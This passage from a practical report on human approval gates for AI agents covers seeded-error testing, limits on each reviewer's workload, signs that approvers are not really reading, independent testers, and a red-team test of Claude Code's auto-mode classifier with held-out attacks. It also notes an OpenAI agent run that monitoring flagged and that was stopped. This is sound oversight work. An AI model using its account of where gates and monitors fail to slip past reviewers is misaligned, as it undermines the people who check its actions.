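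A lack of cancellations is hard to interpret in a small firm. The 24-hour wait with notice to an outsider would stop about four wrong actions a year, so even when it works, about one in every three calendar quarters would pass without a cancellation. The firm can learn more by adding a fake payment to the pending list and seeing whether the outsider cancels it.

Harm found later is the only measure in the table based on confirmed mistakes. Someone can find mistakes sooner by re-reading old approvals without time pressure. As with an audit, a small random sample of all requests could easily contain no bad ones. A sample of 50 from the 100 most dangerous requests would almost certainly contain at least one of the eight wrong actions among those 100, though the reader would still have to recognise it.

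The firm should also time its response once someone notices a problem. Pistillo and colleagues describe how OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes in September, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. The time to first review would have understated how long the agent could keep acting.

### A limit on each approver's workload

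*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends limiting how many reviews each person does in a given period, with a limit for each level of risk. It doesn't suggest figures, and no study has established any for AI actions.

The firm could start by limiting each approver to eight requests a day and three in one sitting, including requests with seeded errors. At 6.4 minutes each, that is about 51 minutes of checking a day, in sessions of about 19 minutes. Screeners at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied usually changed position after about 20 minutes. Even that may be too long for hard work, since CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre, cites a study in which screeners' detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high.

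The approver can read eight requests a day, so the firm's current four are well within the limit. If the firm gave the agent more work and the number rose to 16, eight would go unread each day, leaving a backlog of 40 every working week. The firm would have three ways to respond.

To slow the agents, the gate stops accepting low-priority requests once the approver has eight requests for the day. Software can do this immediately without anyone's permission, so it should be the automatic response. This gives the owner time to choose a lasting one.

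**A second reviewer** could handle the other eight requests, which would take about 213 hours a year. If the firm requires two people to read the same request, each reading counts towards that person's limit.

The owner could narrow what the gate holds by writing allow rules for small, reversible actions until only eight requests a day need a person's approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft favours sending only the higher-impact or uncertain actions to people.

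Turan simulated the third choice. In one version, the reviewer was perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then got steadily worse. In that version, 57% of the dangerous actions went ahead when the gate held every action, compared with 42% when it held 64% of actions. This illustrates how holding more actions can make a gate less safe. However, the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and the test set was mostly difficult cases, so the percentages don't predict what would happen at the firm.

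The firm shouldn't raise the limit just to get through a busy week. It should re-estimate the workload whenever it changes the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points, yet one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6% to reach the same reliability target.

### Signs of failure and how to correct them

| Visible sign | Likely problem | Correction |
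|---|---|---|
| Approvals within seconds | The approver isn't reading | Require the approver to type a detail from the original document, and send them fewer requests |
| Two accounts approve from the same device, moments apart | One person may be using both | Suspend both accounts, recheck their joint approvals and give each person a new login face to face |
| Waits end with the notice unopened | Nobody is watching | Keep the action on hold until a named outsider opens the notice, and replace an outsider who rarely does |
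| Actions go ahead on expired attestations | The software checks that an attestation exists but ignores its date | Make the gate reject expired attestations, and remind the owner two weeks before each one lapses |
| The same kind of emergency override every week | Staff treat the override as the normal route | Stop allowing it for that reason, and arrange an approver for the hours when it keeps happening |

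None of these signs proves misconduct, so the firm should ask for an explanation before accusing anyone. Two honest people may share an office computer, and someone may approve in five seconds because they read the invoice an hour earlier.

Disabling the "Approve" button for 30 seconds doesn't ensure that the approver reviews the request, because they may spend that time reading email. An outsider may also open a notice without understanding it, so the firm should test whether they catch a seeded error. After any of these problems is corrected, someone should recheck the riskiest actions that went through since the first sign of it.

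Override records should include reasons as well as totals. In *Human review*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, tells organisations to log each time a reviewer overrides an AI decision and why. A similar log of emergency overrides would show the firm whether ten of them came from ten different faults or from one unrepaired fault.

### Who should run the tests

The gate's owner may want a good test result. A manager who chose the software may want to look competent, and a firm may want to show its insurer a low miss rate. If the owner writes the tests, the easiest way to get a perfect score is to make the fake requests obvious.

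Someone who doesn't benefit from a good result should run the tests, as with auditors. At the five-person firm, the bookkeeper could write the seeded errors and send the results to the owner. If the owner benefits from a good result, the insurer should choose the tester and receive the results directly.

Airports separate these jobs to some extent. QinetiQ, an outside contractor, creates and manages the test set for Britain's regulated scheme, according to its paper *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*. When America was introducing the technology, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the software would record each screener's responses and that officials at the FAA, the aviation regulator, would use them to judge security teams.

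The tester should keep some tests secret from the people who build the gate. When Apollo tested Claude Code's auto mode, it showed Anthropic one set of successful attacks so that the company could improve the classifier, then tested the new version on a second set that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. An improvement on the first set alone might not have extended to other attacks.

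The tester should also record the number and types of tests before starting, and report every result. Otherwise the owner could run several batches of tests and publish only the best. If approvers miss 10% of errors, running ten batches of 30 tests would give the owner a 35% chance of at least one perfect score.
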